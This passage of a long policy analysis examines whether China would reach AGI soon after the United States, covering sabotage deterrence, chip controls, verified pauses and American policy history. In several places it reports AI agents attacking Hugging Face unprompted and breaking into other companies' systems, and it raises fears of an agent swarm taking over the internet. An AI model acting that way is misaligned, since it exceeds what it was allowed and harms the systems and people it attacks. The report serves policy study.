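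### Whether Washington would use force

The United States has already had a chance to stop China from getting a decisive technology. In 1963 and 1964, officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. The United States had nearly 30,000 warheads, and China had none. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but it did not agree. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

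A modern president would face a much stronger China. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Washington has recently been cautious towards China, for example by delaying its blacklist of Chinese companies. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

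People might become more willing to take risks if they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what the United States should do if China got there first. Participants who believed this took options that could destabilise US-China relations more seriously. The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage was real. That judgement could easily take up most of a six-month lead.

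Doing nothing is therefore the most likely response to a short lead, if only because a government can take months to agree on anything else. The United States could still act at home. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout proposal, for example, it would make itself harder to attack without trying to hold anyone back.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect the two countries to stop each other. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

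Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the reasoning, which starts from the claim that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. A rival that saw such a project coming would regard it as a threat to its survival and would sabotage it, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. Each side would know this, so neither would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already close to this condition. They want governments to make it safer by telling each other clearly how they would respond to particular acts, and by keeping data centres away from cities.

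A little arithmetic shows what the idea depends on. Suppose that a country expects to lose *L* if its rival succeeds, that sabotage has a probability *p* of preventing this, and that sabotage would cost *C* in retaliation and other damage. Sabotage is worth it when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, sabotage is worth it only if its chance of success is above 30%. If the country thinks it would lose only 20 by coming second, sabotage is never worth it, even if success is certain. MAIM can therefore deter a leader only if the follower believes that superintelligence is decisive and the leader knows that the follower believes this. *Against racing to AGI* similarly objects that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it. Many of the Chinese and American officials whose views appear above plainly don't think of AGI this way.

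Critics have also disputed the assumption that *p* is high. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the proposal's basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit the other's AI programme hard enough without using nuclear weapons. If that's right, sabotage would be either too weak to stop a rival's project or too dangerous to carry out.

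A saboteur also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to monitor each other's progress reliably. Progress may also be fastest when monitoring matters most. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the takeoff lasts only about three months, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might have a few weeks to confirm it, decide and act.

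*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone, and therefore expects MAIM to encourage miscalculation. The inequality gives this worry some support. A leader that fears sabotage will hide and protect its computers, which lowers *p* and makes racing safer. The follower then has a reason to strike earlier, before the protection is finished. Nuclear deterrence had a similar problem until both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike. Under MAIM, however, protecting one's own assets weakens deterrence, because it depends on both sides' projects staying vulnerable.

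Better algorithms would weaken it further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a project that needs 90 data centres today will need ten in two years. *Against racing to AGI* therefore expects any such regime to be temporary, though the delay could still give researchers more time to make AI safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance without trying to stop it. They argue that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree on rules beforehand. This is the strongest part of their case, and most of the criticisms don't refute it. But it gives much more reason to expect dangerous crises than to expect sabotage to succeed.

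MAIM also fits poorly with the inevitability argument. It restrains a bid for dominance but allows both countries to have powerful AI as long as neither pulls far ahead. The threat falls on whichever country is ahead, which for now is the United States. If MAIM worked, the United States wouldn't reach superintelligence, so China wouldn't follow it there.

### The Stokes report

Stokes's report, *Superpowers and AGI*, goes further than most in asking what the United States might do to stop China. It describes four phases, which are dangerous when a single country is close to AGI or has it alone, because the country behind then has a reason to act before it is too late. Stokes writes that this "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation (reported in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama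 Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

Stokes focuses mainly on a scenario in which China surprises the United States by reaching AGI first, perhaps through a breakthrough in robotics. He recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options he wants officials to assess include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, even before China has finished its system. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an event after publication, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

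This is not a plan to bomb China, although headlines made it sound like one. Governments study many options they never intend to use, and it is better to discover in an exercise than in a crisis that an option is hopeless. But preparations can alarm the other side. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. Data centres are already targets in war. Iran hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. If American officials publicly discuss striking Chinese data centres, Beijing may hide or harden them and plan attacks on American ones.

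The report also advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's history of stealing American technology would justify this, but warns that for decades American spies haven't organised themselves to collect technological secrets. Chinese theft is sometimes hard to prove in court. The Wire China reports that a California judge has overturned the espionage verdict against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer.

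The advice to steal AGI oddly resembles the inevitability argument. Stokes expects that the United States could follow China quickly by the same routes that would let China follow the United States. If stealing AGI is a realistic plan for the United States, it is at least as realistic for China.

The case that matters for the inevitability argument is the one in which the United States has AGI and China is about to get it. The United States would have less to gain from using force in that case, because it would be trying to keep a lead rather than escape defeat. Its AGI might make an attack more likely to work. But China would know that too, and would have strong reason to warn in advance that it would treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on the country.

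### What could break the chain, and at what price

Whether any of these choices would falsify the argument depends on how long a lag counts as "soon". Suppose that China would normally reach AGI six to nine months after the United States. A sabotage campaign that destroyed half of its chips could lengthen the lag to between eleven and sixteen months. That would refute a claim that China would reach AGI within nine months of the United States, but not a claim that it would do so within two years. To delay China for longer, the United States would have to attack repeatedly, and the targets would be better protected each time.

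China would presumably retaliate in kind. If each country destroyed half of the other's computers, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would stay the same, but the United States would have lost several times as many chips. The United States also has more to lose from attacks on its banks, hospitals and power grid if Chinese hackers have capable AI.

Military strikes might delay China for several years, especially if they reached its chip factories, but they could start a nuclear war. Even a 5% chance of that would be hard to justify to keep a lead of a few months, unless the alternative was almost certain defeat. An American government might think it was if it believed that the leader in AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that belief makes strikes, and therefore nuclear war, more likely.

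A build-up could make China's AGI matter less, but it wouldn't prevent China from reaching AGI. It could therefore undermine the strategic conclusion even if the prediction that China would reach AGI soon after the United States is right. For that to happen, the United States would need either a lead of around two years and growth far beyond anything on record, or a steady flow of further advances that China couldn't match.

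An agreement between the United States and China could keep both countries from reaching AGI, or delay them both, without a war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each side. The United States would have to accept limits of its own while it was still ahead.

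## What the United States should do if China follows soon

American strategists who expect China to reach AGI soon after the United States can try to extend the US lead, prepare for its end, or negotiate limits with Beijing while it lasts. The choice depends mainly on whether US policy can change the length of the lead and how much a few extra months would be worth.

### Lengthening the lead

Anthropic set out a plan of this kind in May 2026. The company attributes China's short lag to loopholes that Washington can close, and aims for a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

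Under the plan, the government would spend more on catching smugglers, restrict renting chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. Congress would make clear that distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and American labs would share information about who is doing it. The government would also encourage AI use at home and promote American chips and models abroad, which would leave Chinese companies fewer customers. The government has since adopted part of the plan, including the November rule on rented chips.

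Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, an American lab makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview was in 2026, and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because its government and companies adopt them faster. In this second version, Huawei and Alibaba also run cheap, slightly weaker models in data centres across the developing world. By Anthropic's account, then, the United States could keep its lead in models and still lose ground to China in adoption.

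A longer lead would give the United States more time, for example to fix software before hostile hackers have the same tools. Using Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost twenty times as many security flaws in a month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic also thinks that labs under less pressure would test their models more carefully, and that safety talks with Beijing would go better if the United States were well ahead. The claim about talks is the most doubtful, because a government that is far behind may suspect that any agreement would keep it there.

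A lead of 12 to 24 months would require more than one or two new rules. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in twelve months. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter, as a chip restriction might do, adds only a month and a half to that time, while halving diffusion adds about twice as much.

In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Whether that is right depends on how much Chinese labs rely on their own research. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in their own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months to that time. If they relied more on their own research and could catch up in nine months, the research cut would still add 0.6 months, but the diffusion cut would add only 0.3. Gan's calibration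 probably understates Chinese research, so Anthropic's emphasis on chips looks reasonable.

Critics think such a plan would intensify the race. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race, because it convinces the rival that holding back is dangerous.

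Beijing has been under American chip controls since 2022 without starting a visible crash programme, which counts against the strongest form of this objection. But a declared plan to be two years ahead by 2028, in a technology that Anthropic says could alter the balance of power, gives Beijing a much clearer reason to hurry. It could also make Beijing less willing to trust an American offer of mutual limits.

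### Preparing for parity

A country that can ride out a nuclear attack and still hit back has less reason to shoot first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply Cold War lessons like this to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States and is driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would instead make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival may field. They aren't trying to win the race or slow it down, so their advice doesn't depend on China arriving second.

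Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official in the Biden administration, doubts there will be a single winner. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished by QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced models and the services built on them, while Chinese companies lead in cheaper systems for the rest of the world and in AI for factories and machines. Kahl thinks Washington made this outcome more likely by agreeing to let China buy H200 chips. In January 2026, he already saw little difference between the two countries' best models for routine work such as translating documents or answering customers.

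If both countries have equally good models, the advantage goes to the one with more assets that a rival can't copy in a few months, such as patched software, automated factories and willing allies. Allies matter partly because they make much of the equipment that China can't buy, and partly because Chinese labs would otherwise win their companies as customers.

Faster adoption may be the cheapest way to gain time. What counts in the field is

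effective lead = lag between the labs + China's adoption delay − American adoption delay.

Suppose that Chinese labs are seven months behind and that the Chinese military takes ten months to put a new model to use. If American planners really used a 20-month-old model in the operations against Iran, the United States would be three months behind in the models its military uses. Halving the American delay to ten months would restore the seven-month lead without new restrictions on China.

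Defences also have to be ready before a crisis, because nobody can choose when it will happen. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans, even though officials could see many of the underlying trends.

This strategy risks leading officials to treat parity as certain and stop trying to keep the lead. Given the chip ratios discussed earlier, unlimited H200 sales could shorten China's lag by about a year compared with no exports or smuggling. If the government sold the chips because it thought China would catch up anyway, it would help China catch up, and tightening the rules later wouldn't recover the chips already sold.

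The United States would also have less time to prepare its defences. At the rate Firefox's developers achieved, a seven-month head start would let them fix as many flaws as they would in nearly twelve years at their normal pace, but a one-month head start would cover less than two years' worth. The rate would surely fall once they had found the easy flaws, and many users install updates late. Still, a longer lead makes it easier to prepare for parity, and a country can prepare while enforcing chip controls.

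### Slowing down together

Amodei (2026) wants American labs to slow down, even though his company wants to lengthen their lead. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

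His plan has three steps, which may overlap. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The United States would then seek coordination with China, while keeping its export controls.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

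A two-week delay would use up little of the American lead. But Amodei thinks labs could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A lead of six to nine months is too short for that, so either the lead has to grow first or China has to slow down too. This may be why the plan combines export controls with talks.

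Gan simulates a rule that resembles the speed limit, in which a lab must do its research with the model it had some months earlier. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single country goes through the takeoff at full speed, and the rule reduces this to 68%. But if a rival is racing, the rule raises the overall risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up, so two countries are running very dangerous systems instead of one.

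Capping capability research at 5% of the leader's compute from the start, and giving 25% to safety research, does much better, reducing the risk to 41%. These percentages depend on the assumed 75%, and Gan did not test Amodei's actual proposal. Still, the results suggest that a rule that makes one country safer can backfire if its rival ignores it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal that would bind China as well as the United States, but does not predict that it will happen. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Under Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and companies train new models only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

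Under the deal, researchers publish their work so that a company can't hide a dangerous breakthrough. Each side also keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, so a country that broke the deal would lose the advantage it was after. AI still advances quickly despite the slowdown. In the scenario, just 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to a summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

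Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an American president would have to compel the labs to cooperate, reorganise the country's data centres and bind the United States to an international regime for a decade. The Chinese government supports cooperation on AI safety but insists on sovereignty and self-reliance. Inspections would still require judgement because, as *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project.

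Delay makes the inspectors' work harder, because the world has more chips every year and China makes more of its own. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh therefore wants Washington to start a registry of advanced chips now. He also wants it to develop equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so companies could keep serving customers while a deal banned new training.

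*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Barnett and Abeyta) proposes a similar coalition led by the two countries. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until AI development could continue safely.

### Would either side be better off racing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against each country's own interest. They start with the usual argument for a race, in which a country scores 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these scores, racing is the dominant strategy because it is better whatever the other side does. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They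 conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

That is only just true. If the other side holds back, a country now scores 3 whether it races or not. If the other side races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore still make racing the better choice.

The case against racing depends on cooperation bringing extra benefits, and the authors think it can, through joint safety research and the prevention of misuse. If these benefits raise the score for mutual restraint to 4, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also hold back is more than 50%. The exact threshold means little because the authors intend the scores mainly as a ranking.

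Someone who says that China will build AGI whatever the United States does is in effect putting the chance of Chinese restraint at zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that China isn't certain to race, and that American restraint, inspections and the threat of sanctions could all make Chinese restraint more likely. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### How long an agreement could last

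Even a country that wants an agreement may be tempted to cheat. Gan models two countries that have paused and could each secretly resume. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time.

Monitors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The discovery helps only if it comes within a window of *w* months, before the cheat has gained a decisive position. The chance of getting away with it is e^(−*mw*), so cheating doesn't pay if

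2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The monitors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because a cheat who is caught loses so much.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 it gains from the pause. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about one discovery every 18 months. An agreement can hold only if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating, which with these numbers requires a window of at least 6.9 months.

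When the pause begins, the follower would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. This window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After one year the window is 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7 months. It falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the countries would not pay for enough monitoring.

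If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough, and the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for the follower to catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and how they change with the assumptions is more informative. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If both countries had to do equal amounts of safety research, it would last until month 25.5. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far longer than any of these periods. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze both countries' chip stocks would remove the problem.

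An agreement is harder to keep when the follower is closer behind the leader. Deterring a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost the two countries couldn't reach an agreement. Chip controls should therefore make an agreement easier to keep. But they could also make it harder to sign because, as Marsh points out, a larger lead gives China more reason to want an agreement and the United States less.

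More fear of AI does not always help deter cheating either. If both governments thought a race had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

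For a pause to work, the first country to finish afterwards must also be able to protect everyone from the other's AI. In the simulation, a two-year mutual pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% with that protection, but only to 79% without it.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman suggest priorities for each of their eight possible futures rather than relying on one forecast. In the table, "limited" means AI that is uneven and hits limits, at least for a while.

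| World | AI | Catching up | China | Main American priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten chip controls as far as possible |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, reassure allies, slow down for safety |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare to withstand attacks; keep racing, but defensively |
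| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term; spread AI early |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into use abroad first |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

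The inevitability argument describes worlds 3 and 4, for which Sullivan and Feldman give different advice. If China is racing, they want the United States to race too, because even a short Chinese lead would leave the United States exposed. If China isn't racing, they find holding back more attractive, because an American breakthrough would soon spread to everyone.

Their advice on chips depends on why catching up is easy. If China has good chips of its own, export controls are nearly useless. If it catches up by stealing or distilling models, controls can still delay it. China's position in 2026 is much closer to the second case.

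Catching up can be easy in one respect and hard in another. Models have been fairly easy to match and chips very hard, so the United States could face world 3 in what each country's best model can do and world 1 in how many copies each can run. The four worlds with limited AI also look less likely than they did when the essay came out in January 2026, because AI research has sped up so much since then. Sullivan and Feldman expected that if superintelligence came within reach, they would drop the question of whether AI will stay limited.

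One recommended approach is to identify the most likely scenario, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do if a different scenario occurred. Policies that work in several scenarios, or that a government can reverse, deserve extra weight.

### Which policies pay whatever the lag

The table applies the same method to China's lag behind the United States in reaching AGI. Each column assumes a different lag if Washington made no other changes.

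| Policy | One month | Six months | Two years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws and prepare for cyber and biological attacks | Urgent | Pays | Pays | Pays, against criminals and other states |
| Adopt AI faster, with care | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Protect model weights | Pays most if theft explains the lag | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Develop inspection tools and a chip registry | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays a little |
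| Tighten chip controls | Limits how many copies China can run | Pays | Helps to keep the lag long | Wasted, unless the controls are the reason |
| Launch a crash programme to be first | Gains very little | Pays if six months is decisive | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Stop for a year without a deal | China overtakes | China draws level | Affordable | Affordable |
| Agree a verified pause | Very hard to keep | Possible if monitoring is cheap | Easier to keep, but less necessary | Unnecessary |

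The first four policies help in every column of the table, so Washington can adopt them without deciding whether China will follow soon. They also cost fairly little compared with a crash programme.

Chip controls are worthwhile in almost every scenario, since even a stolen AGI needs chips to run on. They are also easy to reverse, unlike chip sales. Their main drawback is that they could make Beijing more inclined to hurry and less willing to negotiate.

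A crash programme makes sense only if China is around six months behind and policymakers believe that six months would settle the balance of power. Pausing for a year without a deal would require a longer lead, but the inevitability argument predicts a short one. Someone who is sure that China is close should therefore be wary of American labs either pausing alone or putting all their effort into reaching AGI first.

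### One premise, opposite conclusions

Advocates of speed and advocates of restraint both say that China will have AGI soon anyway. *Against racing to AGI* notes OpenAI's argument that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. The paper itself argues that a close rival is a reason to slow down. If China can always stay close, the United States is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, so by racing it would accept a greater risk of catastrophe for a smaller prize.

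The two camps disagree about how much a few months matter, but they may also mean different things by "anyway". If China will reach AGI on a fixed date whatever the United States does, each month of American delay shortens the American lead by a month. But if China will reach AGI six months after the United States, whenever that is, American restraint delays both countries and leaves the lead unchanged.

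In Gan's model, a follower that partly copies the leader falls between these cases. In the earlier example, Chinese labs stay six months behind, and their own research runs at 36% of American speed. If American labs halved their speed, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would eventually slow to the same pace, about 2.6 months behind. Both countries would reach AGI later. If American labs slowed below 36% of their present speed, Chinese labs would eventually overtake them.

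The case for the United States slowing down alone therefore gets weaker as Chinese labs discover more for themselves. In *America First*, mtslive suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. If that share were high, American labs could agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for Beijing, and still keep most of their lead.

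## How successive administrations have planned

No American president has published a plan for AGI with an estimate of how far China is behind the United States. The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both acted on beliefs about the gap, but outsiders have to infer those beliefs from speeches, rules and licences. The administrations' decisions are also inconsistent, since some make sense only if others were mistakes.

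### Biden: "as large of a lead as possible"

For years the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

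Some experts thought at the time that the United States was at least three years ahead (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). In setting his aim, Sullivan also assumed that Washington could lengthen the lead. So Biden's team never accepted the strongest form of the inevitability argument, that China will get AGI whatever the United States does.

The department gave mainly military reasons for the controls, such as weapons design and battlefield decisions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that fear of China reaching AGI first was also part of the motive, and that it grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It cites Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior staff at the end of his term and found that every conversation "came back to China". Departing officials have a reason to present four years of decisions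 as one plan, and the article argues that AI companies oversold the race. But the account fits later remarks by officials such as Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, who said in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, probably during Trump's second term.

The controls took several attempts. The first version covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. The department extended the controls to such chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted Chinese companies across the chip supply chain.

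Two decisions late in Biden's term went beyond restricting China's access to chips. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and made tracking foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. Sullivan warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose to a country that put its own to use sooner. A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, while most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

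DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Biden's term ended. The US lead, which experts in 2022 had estimated in years, was now a matter of months. That counts against their estimates, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls, because DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s that Nvidia could sell legally until late 2023. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

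### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and give their orders priority over others. Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the incoming president. The think tank urged several such programmes at once, including a computing cluster run by a general on a military base near Washington, and complained that Biden had favoured "pilot programs".

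Both proposals assumed that China was close and determined, and that being first mattered a great deal. The evidence for Chinese determination was thin. The memo relied on two Beijing institutes whose stated goal is AGI, and on Xi Jinping's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Such claims have a poor record. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

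Neither administration adopted the idea. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, and AI companies still build the models.

### Trump: winning by selling

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the worldwide chip rule, his Commerce Department withdrew it, saying it would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

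The decision to withdraw the rule looks different after Kimi K3, because the rule would have capped chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese labs went on to rent large amounts of compute. Eighteen months after the withdrawal, the department required licences for chips going to both countries. The caps might not have stopped the rentals, since a limit of 50,000 H100s still allows a large training run, but they would have limited how many labs could do such runs at once.

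The administration also changed its mind about the H20. It blocked sales in April 2025, allowed them in July, and then took 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Trump's advisers were less worried about AGI than Biden's had been. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", but progress in 2026 has made that judgement look premature.

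The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and calls itself a "roadmap to win the race". According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the plan's premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On that premise, China could reach AGI six months after the United States and still lose the race, if most of the world ran on American chips and software. The plan doesn't estimate the lag, and its goal doesn't require an estimate.

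At a conference in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Sacks had long argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Officials reportedly also thought the sales would change little because they expected Huawei to make a few million of its best chips in 2026, which is the inevitability argument applied to chips.

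Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is lower, and half of that output is chips with slow memory, which suggests that the forecast was too high. The effort to keep Chinese developers dependent has also gone badly so far, because Beijing has held back its companies' H200 purchases, which it can do even when a US president licenses the sale.

### Kimi K3, the accord and the November rule

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, two of Trump's advisers gave explanations that supported different policies. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, is quoted as writing "This is how you lose the AI race" and blaming American bans on data centres and plans for agencies to approve models before release.

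Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the administration's accusations against Moonshot. He blamed distillation and banned chips, some of them in Thailand. The chips were GB300s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, and a memo in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Better enforcement would lengthen the lag if Kratsios was right, but it would do much less if China was close because its labs were good and America was slowing itself down. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

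Two months later, the administration was under pressure over American models, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

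The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who had asked for a slowdown that month, signed it but called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as closed. The accord contained no binding limit on the pace of development, so it did not reduce the United States' lead over China and gave Beijing nothing to match.

The November rule on overseas data centres reflected Kratsios's explanation of K3 rather than Sacks's. Four days after the rule took effect, Scissors and Wong (2026) complained in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington still protected loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the race.

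### Conflicting assumptions about the lag

| Decision or position | What it assumes about China's lag |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | It is long, and chip controls can make it longer |
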